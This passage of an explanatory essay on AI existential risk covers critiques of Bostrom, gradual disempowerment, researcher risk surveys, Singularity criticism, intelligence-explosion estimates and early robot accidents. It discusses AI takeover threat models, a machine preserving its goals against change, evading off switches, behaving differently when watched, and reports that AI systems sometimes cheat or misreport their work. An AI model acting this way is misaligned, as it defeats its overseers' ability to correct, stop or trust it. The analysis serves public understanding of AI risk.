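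Critics think such stories leave out the practical difficulties. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a virus depends on getting the order, temperature and surroundings of many steps right, and that the attempt would most likely fail. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that nobody can prove or disprove the prediction.

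Pessimists reply that they don't need to know the plan, just as a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can predict the result without predicting the moves. This is a fair answer to the demand for details, but it makes the prediction even harder to test, which was Khlaaf's complaint. The result in chess also depends on the starting position. A grandmaster who starts without a queen and both rooks can lose to an ordinary club player, and humans would start with control of the power stations, the factories and the armies. How long they kept that advantage would depend on how many of these they connected to AI systems.

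Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, doubts that more intelligence brings a matching increase in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over nature. Davis answers that much larger increases in earlier animals brought no such power. A superintelligence might have no more mastery over people than an elephant has over mice, despite its much bigger brain. He also argues that extra speed only saves time, since a machine ten times slower can do the same work given ten times as long. But time matters in a conflict, where a defender who needs ten weeks to find a flaw loses to an attacker who finds it in one.

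The claim also requires one side to get far ahead. Bostrom expresses the speed of progress as dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, O is the effort and skill put into improving the system, and R is how strongly the system resists improvement. Like the earlier growth model, the formula does not specify how strong the feedback is. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) calls the formula decorative in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. Davis adds that intelligence may not be a single quantity.

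People who give the four claims different probabilities can reach very different estimates of the chance that all four are true. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, that chance is about 66%. At 70% each it is 24%, and at 50% each it is 6%. Yudkowsky distrusts such calculations because people who divide an event into stages tend to give each stage too low a probability. The calculation also leaves out disasters that could happen even if some of the four claims were false.

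### Losing control without a rebellion

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe one such disaster in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need human authors and audiences. If AI systems could fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to serve human interests.

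Every AI system in this story could do exactly what its owner asks. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses business to one that lets AI decide, so it hands its decisions to AI too. Governments that fall behind their rivals do the same. These changes reinforce one another. For example, people who earn less have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to pass laws that protect their income. People may eventually be unable to take back power, even though no machine seized it.

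Joy had already worried about this. His essay quotes a passage he found in a book by Kurzweil, about people drifting into such dependence on machines that they must accept all the machines' decisions. Joy was troubled to learn that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, but he still thought the reasoning deserved an answer.

David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the Los Angeles Times in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people already delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war, and that "we are handing over more and more power" to it as it automates the economy. States that live on oil are a loose precedent, because a government can more easily ignore its citizens when it does not need their taxes.

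The gradual route does not require a power-seeking machine or a hard takeoff, so it is easier to believe than a sudden revolt. But the slow pace also gives people time to respond. Citizens could keep their votes, shares and legal rights after their labour has lost its value, much as pensioners do today. But pensioners depend on an economy and a state that other people run, and nobody knows whether those rights would last if hardly anyone had the power to defend them. It is also hard to say when delegation becomes irreversible. A company can drop a piece of software, but a country may be unable to give up AI once its power grid, courts and army all depend on it.

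### Three questions from Wilks

Wilks, a pioneer of language processing by computer, thought Bostrom's book resembled science fiction more than a study of AI, and he questioned three of its assumptions.

He asked why a superintelligence would keep its goals fixed. People revise their aims when circumstances change, and a species that could not do so would probably die out. Programmers could give a machine fixed goals, but a superintelligence could override them, so it would have to choose to keep them. Bostrom replies that a system judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. A pacifist would refuse a pill that made him enjoy killing, because he can foresee that he would then kill people. A system could keep its final goal for the same reason while changing its methods freely. This argument is strongest for a system with one clear goal. Humans do not have one, and they often let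 love, religion or education change what they want. Neural networks may be more like humans in this respect, but a machine whose goals drift unpredictably would hardly be easier to control.

Wilks also asked why there would be only one superintelligence. Several might arise, and he saw cooperation, especially with equals, as a mark of intelligence. Bostrom expects a single winner because he considers a fast takeoff likely. If capability doubles every month, a project with a six-month lead is 64 times as capable as its nearest rival. If it doubles every year, the same lead makes the project only about 40% more capable. Wilks's objection is stronger in a soft takeoff, but it doesn't show that people would be safe. They would not be the machines' equals, and the machines could cooperate with one another while ignoring human interests.

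Wilks's remaining question was why the machine's values would be hostile, and he complained that Bostrom never explains where such values would come from. He suggested that a superintelligence might admire its creators, as religious people have worshipped theirs without asking how intelligent they were. The best reply is that indifference would be enough to cause a catastrophe, just as a construction crew can pave over an anthill without having anything against ants. A machine that revered people would be much safer, but someone would have to explain why training would produce reverence. Wilks has a point about Bostrom's book, because Bostrom wrote much more about what a machine would do with strange values than about how it would acquire them. Yudkowsky and Soares try to fill that gap with their account of training.

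### Davis on ethics and off switches

Davis accepts that a general AI could be dangerous but denies that ethical behaviour is especially hard to build in. Bostrom worried that programmers would have to define moral terms all the way down to operations on a computer's memory. Davis replies that the same is true of vision and every other ability Bostrom expects engineers to achieve. A machine that manipulates people expertly would also have to understand what they consider right and wrong, and he sees no obvious technical obstacle to making it follow a morality it understands.

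Davis proposes a rule that anyone can understand. The developers choose a group of admirable people who are now dead, and tell the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The people must be dead so that the AI cannot manipulate their opinions. Davis claims only that a machine that followed this rule would not exterminate or enslave anyone, not that the rule captures the whole of ethics. He would trust a machine guided by the morality of 1700 more than one that worked out its own.

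Developments since 2014 have confirmed part of this. Language models can discuss everyday moral questions sensibly, although no programmer defined the moral terms for them, so Bostrom's worry about definitions now looks misplaced. The strongest reply to Davis is that understanding morality is different from caring about it, since a con artist also knows what honest people expect. Developers can tell a system to respect the judgment of admirable people who have died, but they must rely on training to make it do so, and its behaviour is the easiest thing for them to check. Existing models refuse many harmful requests, which suggests that training can instil some moral limits. It is less clear that those limits would hold in a system that can tell when people are watching.

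Davis also thinks an off switch is easy to provide. Engineers could hide a device inside a robot that cuts its power, or sets off a small grenade, when it receives a signal. Wilks, though critical of Bostrom's argument, makes a point about hidden rewards for an AI that also applies to a hidden switch. He notes that hackers keep finding what other people hide, and he asks why a superintelligence would be worse at it. Disabling one robot would also leave copies of its software intact on other computers, and a switch helps only if somebody decides to use it in time.

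Davis concedes that something can always go wrong, and he would not object to rules that halt AI research far short of human intelligence. He added in 2014 that such rules would not need to affect any research in the foreseeable future, a claim that is harder to believe now.

### What AI researchers expect

Several surveys have asked AI researchers how likely they think a catastrophe is. The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known series. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey asked some respondents for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

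The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. The question covers both extinction and lasting disempowerment, so the figures are not estimates of extinction alone.

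Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The outcomes ranged from extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to extremely bad, such as human extinction. Many researchers, like Amodei and Bostrom, had both hopes and fears. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

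The respondents were also unsure about the intelligence explosion. The median respondent gave roughly even odds that the argument for a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years, is broadly correct. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of reaching human level, and a 60% chance that it would be within thirty years.

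AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. As Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. They removed replies from people they had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580. On the same general question, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. When they combined three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

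The doubling of the median makes the change in opinion look larger than it is. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The median also depends on how the question is worded. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, the three versions of the question already had medians of either 5% or 10% in 2023.

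The low response rate leaves more room for error. If everyone who ignored the 2024 invitation would have put the risk below 10%, the share of researchers at or above that level would be about 5% instead of 51%. Such an extreme bias is unlikely. Grace and colleagues found that most groups replied at similar rates in 2023, but they could not compare the opinions of people who replied with those of people who didn't. According to the paper on the newer survey, its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

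Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the question's framing promotes a bleak view. The surveys contain strong evidence that framing matters in general. In the 2024 answers, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, but at every occupation only by 2098, though the two events are nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes a similar gap in the earlier survey and adds that experts have no track record on this kind of prediction, so nobody can tell how well calibrated they are.

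Who is asked matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes asking nearly the same question of people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University. Kauk asked 241 language models the original question.

| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
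| Audience at the Harvard event | between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |
| Language models, 2026 | 10.0% | 10.2% |

The models' answers were much more alike than the researchers' were, and 88% of the models' answers gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. Kauk warns that these answers probably reflect human writing, including published surveys, so their similarity adds little independent evidence.

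Estimates from individual insiders tend to be higher. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about 50%, without a time limit. The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with Irving and eleven other current and former laboratory employees. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits they are not a representative sample. Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said nobody knows how to estimate it.

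Some widely quoted figures refer to much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue. Their examples of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. A single severe hurricane can cause financial losses that large.

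A smaller, more recent poll found a similar mix of hope and fear. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Playtech article, reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Of these, 48.5% expected AI to have a good or very good long-run effect on humanity, while 9.7% expected an extremely bad one. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

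Researchers who take the danger seriously disagree about whether to slow down. In the 2024 survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. But when AI Impacts asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace.

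## Why do critics object to the idea of a single wondrous event?

Many critics doubt that an intelligence explosion will split history into a before and an after, as both optimists and pessimists expect. Some think believers are retelling an old religious story in technological terms. Others complain that people use the word "Singularity" in place of an explanation. Still others expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. A more technical group doubts that machines can keep speeding up their own improvement, and researchers have begun to test whether they can.

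### A religious story?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College, uses "Apocalyptic AI" to name a set of beliefs that the roboticist Hans Moravec developed in the late twentieth century and Kurzweil popularized. An apocalypse, in the strict sense, is a text in which God reveals hidden things, often the end of the present world. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) summarize how these beliefs borrow their structure from Jewish and Christian texts, including 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation.

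The story starts in a world divided between mind and body, and between machine and biology. People are unhappy in it because their brains learn slowly and their bodies die. Then a glorious new world replaces the old one. Moravec called it the Mind Fire, a civilization of thinking machines that sweeps across the universe. People can join it by uploading their minds into machines, much as St Paul promised believers new bodies that would not decay. The order of events is also similar. In Revelation, Jesus rules the earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates the New Jerusalem. In the Singularity story, technology makes a paradise on Earth before machines replace biological life.

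Some believers have spoken in nearly religious terms. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes the young Yudkowsky, who in 2001 wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible and called this the "Interim Meaning of Life". Thorstad also notes that companies already sell brain preservation to people who hope for a digital afterlife. For some customers, starting the procedure while they are alive may preserve the brain better, but it kills them, so it matters a good deal whether the promised growth will come.

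In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci attributes beliefs about the Singularity to the Jewish and Christian ideas that pervade Western culture. He traces how those beliefs spread through Rolling Stone, IEEE Spectrum and official US government reports, and adds that other attitudes are common in Japan. If engineers with the same machines but a different religious background have different expectations, culture explains part of the belief, though one country is a small sample.

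The comparison fits some people much better than others. Geraci built it from the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil, so it fits them best. Good's 1965 paper does not depend on uploading or immortality, and Amodei rejects the idea of a world transformed within days. Yudkowsky and Soares now predict an end of the world with no New Jerusalem after it.

In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute make the harsher charge that believers in the Singularity are fideists, people whose belief rests on faith instead of reason or evidence. They apply a method for classifying people's grounds for believing in things that are both important and unseen, and find neither rational argument nor observation behind belief in the Singularity. Kierkegaard defended faith of this kind in Christianity, but the Bringsjords point out that even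 religious thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz considered it little more than wishful thinking.

A claim can resemble religion and still be true. J. Robert Oppenheimer used a line of Hindu scripture to describe a real explosion, the first nuclear test. The resemblance can, however, explain why people believe a claim. If many people would find the story attractive whether or not it was true, its popularity is poor evidence for it, but this does not affect the strength of Good's argument.

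The history of apocalyptic movements is also a reason to be cautious about dates. Geraci and Robinson's symposium grew out of a conference in Bedford, England, held in the garden of a sect called the Panacea Society. The sect's last member had died there in 2012, still waiting for Jesus to return.

The Bringsjords' charge that believers in the Singularity rely on faith depends entirely on their claim that believers have no evidence. Someone who accepts the Singularity because of a bad argument is mistaken, but is not relying on faith. A critic has to answer the arguments to show that they are bad, and after that, calling the belief faith adds nothing. The charge was also easier to make in 2011, when nobody could observe AI systems doing AI research.

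### Wonder in place of explanation

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt Technical University, complained in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that the story of the Singularity is so bold that people forget to doubt it. He began by denying that technology is accelerating at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change, chiefly computers and the contraceptive pill. He had watched men walk on the Moon "with little to come of it".

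One reader who commented under the essay at first shared Nordmann's impression, but he came to the opposite opinion after trying to list the changes in everyday life since about 1957 and finding a great many. Neither man had a way of weighing antibiotics against the internet, so their dispute has no obvious resolution. The reader's better point was that past acceleration is only supporting evidence. Engineers could build a self-improving machine even after a century of slow progress. Nordmann's family history is evidence against Kurzweil's accelerating change, but hardly against Good's loop.

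Nordmann's criticism of careless extrapolation is more convincing. In 2002 people could send a computer two bits a minute directly from their brains, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that this kind of communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. But if the rate had kept growing twentyfold every four years, it would have reached about 1.4 million bits a minute by 2020, or some 180,000 letters, far more than anyone can think of in a minute. Nordmann joked that the computer would eventually transmit thoughts before people had them. The extrapolation also left out the real obstacle, the tiring concentration needed to send each bit.

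Nordmann argued that experts let exaggerated claims pass because large projects combine many subjects. Experts are strict about exaggeration in their own subjects but have to take others' word for the rest. A physiologist and an electronics engineer working together, for example, each trust what the other says about their own field. Nordmann thought that public debate therefore neglected the problems that technology was already causing.

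Colin Allen, a philosopher who works on machine ethics, wrote in *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011) that many believers in the Singularity assume that intelligence is fundamentally a computational process. The optimists among them also assume that superhuman machines will be friendly. Allen was sceptical about the Singularity and thought that friendly AI would need considerable scientific progress on several fronts.

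Allen's doubt about computation matters less than it seems to, because an intelligence explosion needs machines that can do AI research, whether or not they think as people do. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, replying to Allen, suggested that a network might learn good judgment from examples, as children do, and that engineers might then copy the skill from one machine to another. Developers now make AI systems in much this way, although they still can't explain in detail how the systems work. So engineers can build capable machines without first explaining intelligence. Later developments do support Allen's caution on one point, since a machine that nobody can explain is much harder to predict or control.

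A related objection concerns the comparison of superhuman AI to a black hole, whose event horizon hides what lies beyond it. Anne Corwin (2007), in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, reports that several speakers at that conference made this comparison. But being unable to predict what happens after some point doesn't show that anything special happens at that point. For example, meteorologists can't say much about the weather three weeks from now, even though nothing special happens to the weather then.

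Thorstad cites a model that Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published in 1960, in which the world's population, if it kept growing as it had, would become infinite in 2026. It is now 2026, and there are a little over eight billion people. In 2019, the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The infinity was a product of the equation, and demographers could infer from it only that the equation would stop working.

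Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, adds two mathematical objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He notes that many believers predict only exponential growth, which is not a singularity in Hutter's strict sense. He also points out that the shape of the curve depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, and that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

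Still, a forecast can fail because something important in the world has changed. Von Foerster's model failed partly because people began having fewer children. Forecasts based on human behaviour would also fail if machines smarter than people began to make the important decisions. But a believer in the Singularity has to argue for that change directly, and can't use the failure of prediction as evidence for it.

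### A period or an event?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the keynote talk at the 2007 conference. According to Corwin, he suggested thinking of the Singularity as a period rather than an event. He expected computing and robots to spread gradually through society, partly because ageing populations would need their help. He thought accidentally creating a powerful AI was about as likely as accidentally building a Boeing 747 in the back yard.

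Brooks also warned against imagining future machines in an otherwise unchanged world. Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloons in the eighteenth century could not have worried sensibly about aircraft noise or crowded skies. He expected many people to have brain implants and other modifications by the time anyone builds a superhuman AI, so the machines would arrive in a society different from today's.

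Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, developed a similar view in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products. The last two steps are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in charge of AI, and a growing share of jobs to consist of directing and checking it.

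Whether a change looks like a period or an event depends partly on the timescale. The Industrial Revolution lasted for generations, but it looks like a sudden jump on a graph of the past ten thousand years. Altman's gentle singularity is also a period to the people living through it. Brooks, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly predict that the period will be long enough for people to adapt.

The critics' strongest evidence is the slow adoption of earlier technologies, but AI companies may be an exception. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put a better AI system to work on its own research almost immediately, without finding customers or waiting for a regulator. The work is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and the company knows its own procedures better than anyone else. Brooks's 747 comparison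 is also less reassuring now, because the leading companies are deliberately trying to automate AI research.

Change could therefore be fast inside the laboratory while it remains slow outside. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates the narrow abilities that help AI systems improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter for the rest of the economy. The narrow ones could accelerate while the broad ones do not, for example because nobody has enough data on practical work. An AI system might then be excellent at reducing the cost of training but mediocre at running a warehouse.

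If that happened, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy and still miss the danger. Slow adoption delays the benefits of AI more than some of its harms. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines, both of which AI could help design. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture, ship and administer a vaccine.

### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

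Thorstad is willing to assume that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He objects to believers' expectation that growth will then keep accelerating until machines are perhaps a thousand times as intelligent as people. Ordinary exponential growth can be much too slow for that. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year and twenty years with a doubling every two years, but less than eighteen months in one of Bostrom's models. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs unusually strong evidence.

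His best-known reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, and the rest are deeper and more cautious. Research in several fields has become harder in this way.

| Field | Years | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 1950s to 2000s | From over 40 approved drugs per billion dollars of research to fewer than one |
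| Crops | 1971 to 1991 | Research spending rose by over 60%, while growth in yields fell by 15% |
| Computer chips | 1971 to 2014 | The same pace of progress came to need 18 times as much research |

By these figures, a dollar of crop research produced about half as much growth at the end of the period as at the start. Thorstad argues that employing machines as researchers would not solve the problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

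This is true, but AI research differs from drug research because a more efficient AI system lets its owner run more AI researchers on the same computers, whereas a new drug does not produce more chemists. Each advance therefore adds to the research effort, and the outcome depends on whether that effort grows faster than further advances become harder to find. The history of chips is also more encouraging to believers than the figure of 18 suggests. Research effort doubled about four times between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than twenty times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. This growth caused no explosion, because transistors don't design chips by themselves.

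Bottlenecks are a harder problem for believers. If machines greatly speed up nine-tenths of a 100-day project but can't speed up the rest, the project still takes at least ten days, so it becomes at most ten times as fast. Thorstad expects some steps to be hard to speed up, such as mining materials, building factories and generating electricity. But even at ten times the present speed, a decade of AI progress would fit into a year. A bottleneck of this size rules out infinite growth but still allows a change that society would struggle to handle.

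Another objection concerns the physical limits of hardware. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that tightly packed circuits overheat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These facts limit hardware, but we can infer less from them about how much more efficiently software could use existing chips.

He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, performance improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

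Walsh's remark about scales also applies to the Elo ratings of chess and Go players. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo points is exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad invites believers to propose another measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and one candidate is the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Chan and colleagues report that in 2023 the best systems could do only AI research tasks that take human experts seconds, and that they can now do some that take hours or days. Developers also used far more computing power over those years, so this does not show that each unit of computing power achieves more than before.

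Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's formula, which divides effort by resistance, is hard to answer. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays the same, growth is exponential. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumed that resistance falls as intelligence rises, which gives the r = 2 curve in the earlier growth model. To support this, he supposed that machine capability had been doubling every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law. But effort on chips had risen eighteenfold, and doubling the hardware does not double the intelligence.

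### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave a careful defence of the intelligence explosion in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). His argument rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The gains in Good's loop would then not shrink from one generation to the next. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, the 73rd is about a thousand times as capable as the first, and if each generation also arrives quickly, the result is an explosion.

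Chalmers expected a 10% increase in intelligence to bring improvements of much more than 10% in the next generation. He argued that even among humans, a fairly small difference in ability can have enormous results, and gave the example of Alan Turing, who helped to design the computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad replies that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that progress was fast then and still expect it to slow. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to do his work. Chalmers can reply that his argument works as well for design skill alone. But the example doesn't support that version of the argument, because the machines Turing designed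 weren't good at designing machines.

The argument is very sensitive to diminishing returns. If the first improvement is 10% and each later one is nine-tenths as large as the one before, so the second is 9% and the third 8.1%, capability never rises above about 2.7 times its starting level. Thorstad's objection holds even if the slowdown is this mild, provided it continues. Chalmers's argument depends on there being no such slowdown for a long time, which an example from the 1940s can't show.

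Walsh disputes a different step, Chalmers's view that once people had made a human-level AI by machine learning, they would probably soon be able to improve the learning method. He answers that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to learn. Systems that recognized speech superbly in 2016 did nothing to improve their underlying algorithms, and people find it easier to learn French than to become better at learning in general. Walsh still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but thought that people might have to do much of the programming "painfully ourselves". This last point is weaker now that AI systems write most of the code at the companies that develop them.

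### What researchers found in 2026

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on its own automation. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. The share of its research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that its own models made these ratings. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, OpenAI reported that AI systems routinely did research tasks that would take its staff days.

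AI systems can do a large share of the work without making it much faster. Anthropic also said in 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of its progress, and the two findings are compatible. If AI systems did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their previous speed, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. The calculation is rough, because AI also helps people with their share and does work that nobody would otherwise have done. Chan and colleagues add that the systems still sometimes cheat, misreport their work or fail at debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

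Tom Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and his co-authors, mostly university economists, tried to measure the feedback loop. They asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. The answer depends on the product of three quantities: the effect of research effort on algorithms, the effect of better algorithms on AI systems, and the effect of better AI systems on research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1, while a product below 1 means the feedback helps for a while and then fades.

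They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their estimate, the loop would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the actual gain has been about 9% per point, roughly 60% of what the loop needs. At that level, an outside improvement leads to another 60% as large, then one 36% as large, and so on, until the total is about two and a half times the original, which would speed up progress substantially without causing an explosion.

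Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate a rough calculation, and they think the gain per point has been rising lately. One of the basic inputs is uncertain, since published estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year. They also expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of a system and then runs out of room to improve it further. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half.

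Chan and colleagues are more inclined to expect an explosion. Their paper has 22 authors, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark have access to information outsiders lack, and their employers benefit when people believe that AI is powerful. Chan and colleagues agree with Cunningham and colleagues that the loop has not reached the threshold, but they add that newer systems are probably getting close.

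Much of their case concerns what would happen after full automation. They use a number called the returns to research effort, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Once machines do all the research, more efficient software allows more machine researchers to run on the same chips. With returns of 0.5, a first doubling of effort leads to another half a doubling, then a quarter, and effort levels off at four times where it started. With returns of 1.5, the first doubling leads to another one and a half doublings, then two and a quarter, and each round is larger than the last.

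Chan and colleagues cite estimated returns of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This is consistent with the lower figure from Cunningham and colleagues, because they measured a loop in which people still do much of the work. Returns above 1 don't speed up the loop while AI systems add too little to research effort.

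These estimates are the best answer so far to Thorstad's fishing-pond argument, since they account for the growing difficulty of research and still come out above 1. They answer the objection about bottlenecks much less well. AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on expensive computers. If those experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, the limited data available imply that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows whether the experiments have to grow in this way. Training time could also be a bottleneck. If progress were ten times faster, a year's worth would take about five weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers would have to shorten their training runs considerably or keep improving a model they had already trained.

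Thorstad could also point out that all this evidence is local, like Chalmers's example of Turing. Returns of 1.2 in the recent past do not show that returns will stay above 1 while capability grows a thousandfold. But a much smaller explosion would still worry Chan and colleagues, who use the term for any AI-driven acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less. Thorstad has good reason to doubt thousandfold growth, but his arguments do not rule out this smaller explosion.

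Better data could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much computing power AI companies use to run AI systems as researchers, and only indirect estimates of how much they use for experiments. The companies could supply both numbers, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making them report how they divide their research spending.

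## How do ordinary automated machines cause accidents?

A record of accidents going back almost half a century shows how automated machines go wrong, which estimates of how fast AI could improve don't. An accident is harm, or a breach of set limits, that an automated system causes without anyone intending it. A factory robot, a radiation machine, a group of trading programs and a self-driving test car all caused serious accidents without pursuing any goal against their operators.

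### A robot that could not detect people

Robert Williams worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where a robotic system five storeys high stored and fetched parts. In January 1979 he went into the storage area while the system was running, and the arm of a one-ton robot hit him in the head and killed him. He was 25, and he is the first person known to have been killed by a robot.

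Two accounts of Williams's death agree that he was within reach of a moving machine, but they differ on why. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the robot was too slow and Williams was fetching a part himself. Judge Sullivan of the Michigan Court of Appeals wrote that Williams had entered the third level to investigate a malfunction, and dated the death a day later than the museum does.

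Williams's family sued the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries. They argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers that it was near. The jury took two and a half hours to award them $10 million. A verdict on liability is weaker evidence about the cause than an engineering investigation, but the physical explanation is simply that the robot moved its arm the same way whether or not somebody was standing there.

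Factories now usually put such robots behind fences, with gates that cut the power when somebody opens them. The cutoff works even if the robot's software is faulty. But on either account of Williams's death, he went in because the machine was not working properly. A safety plan therefore has to cover breakdowns and repairs, when people get close to the machine, as well as normal running.

### Software in place of safety hardware

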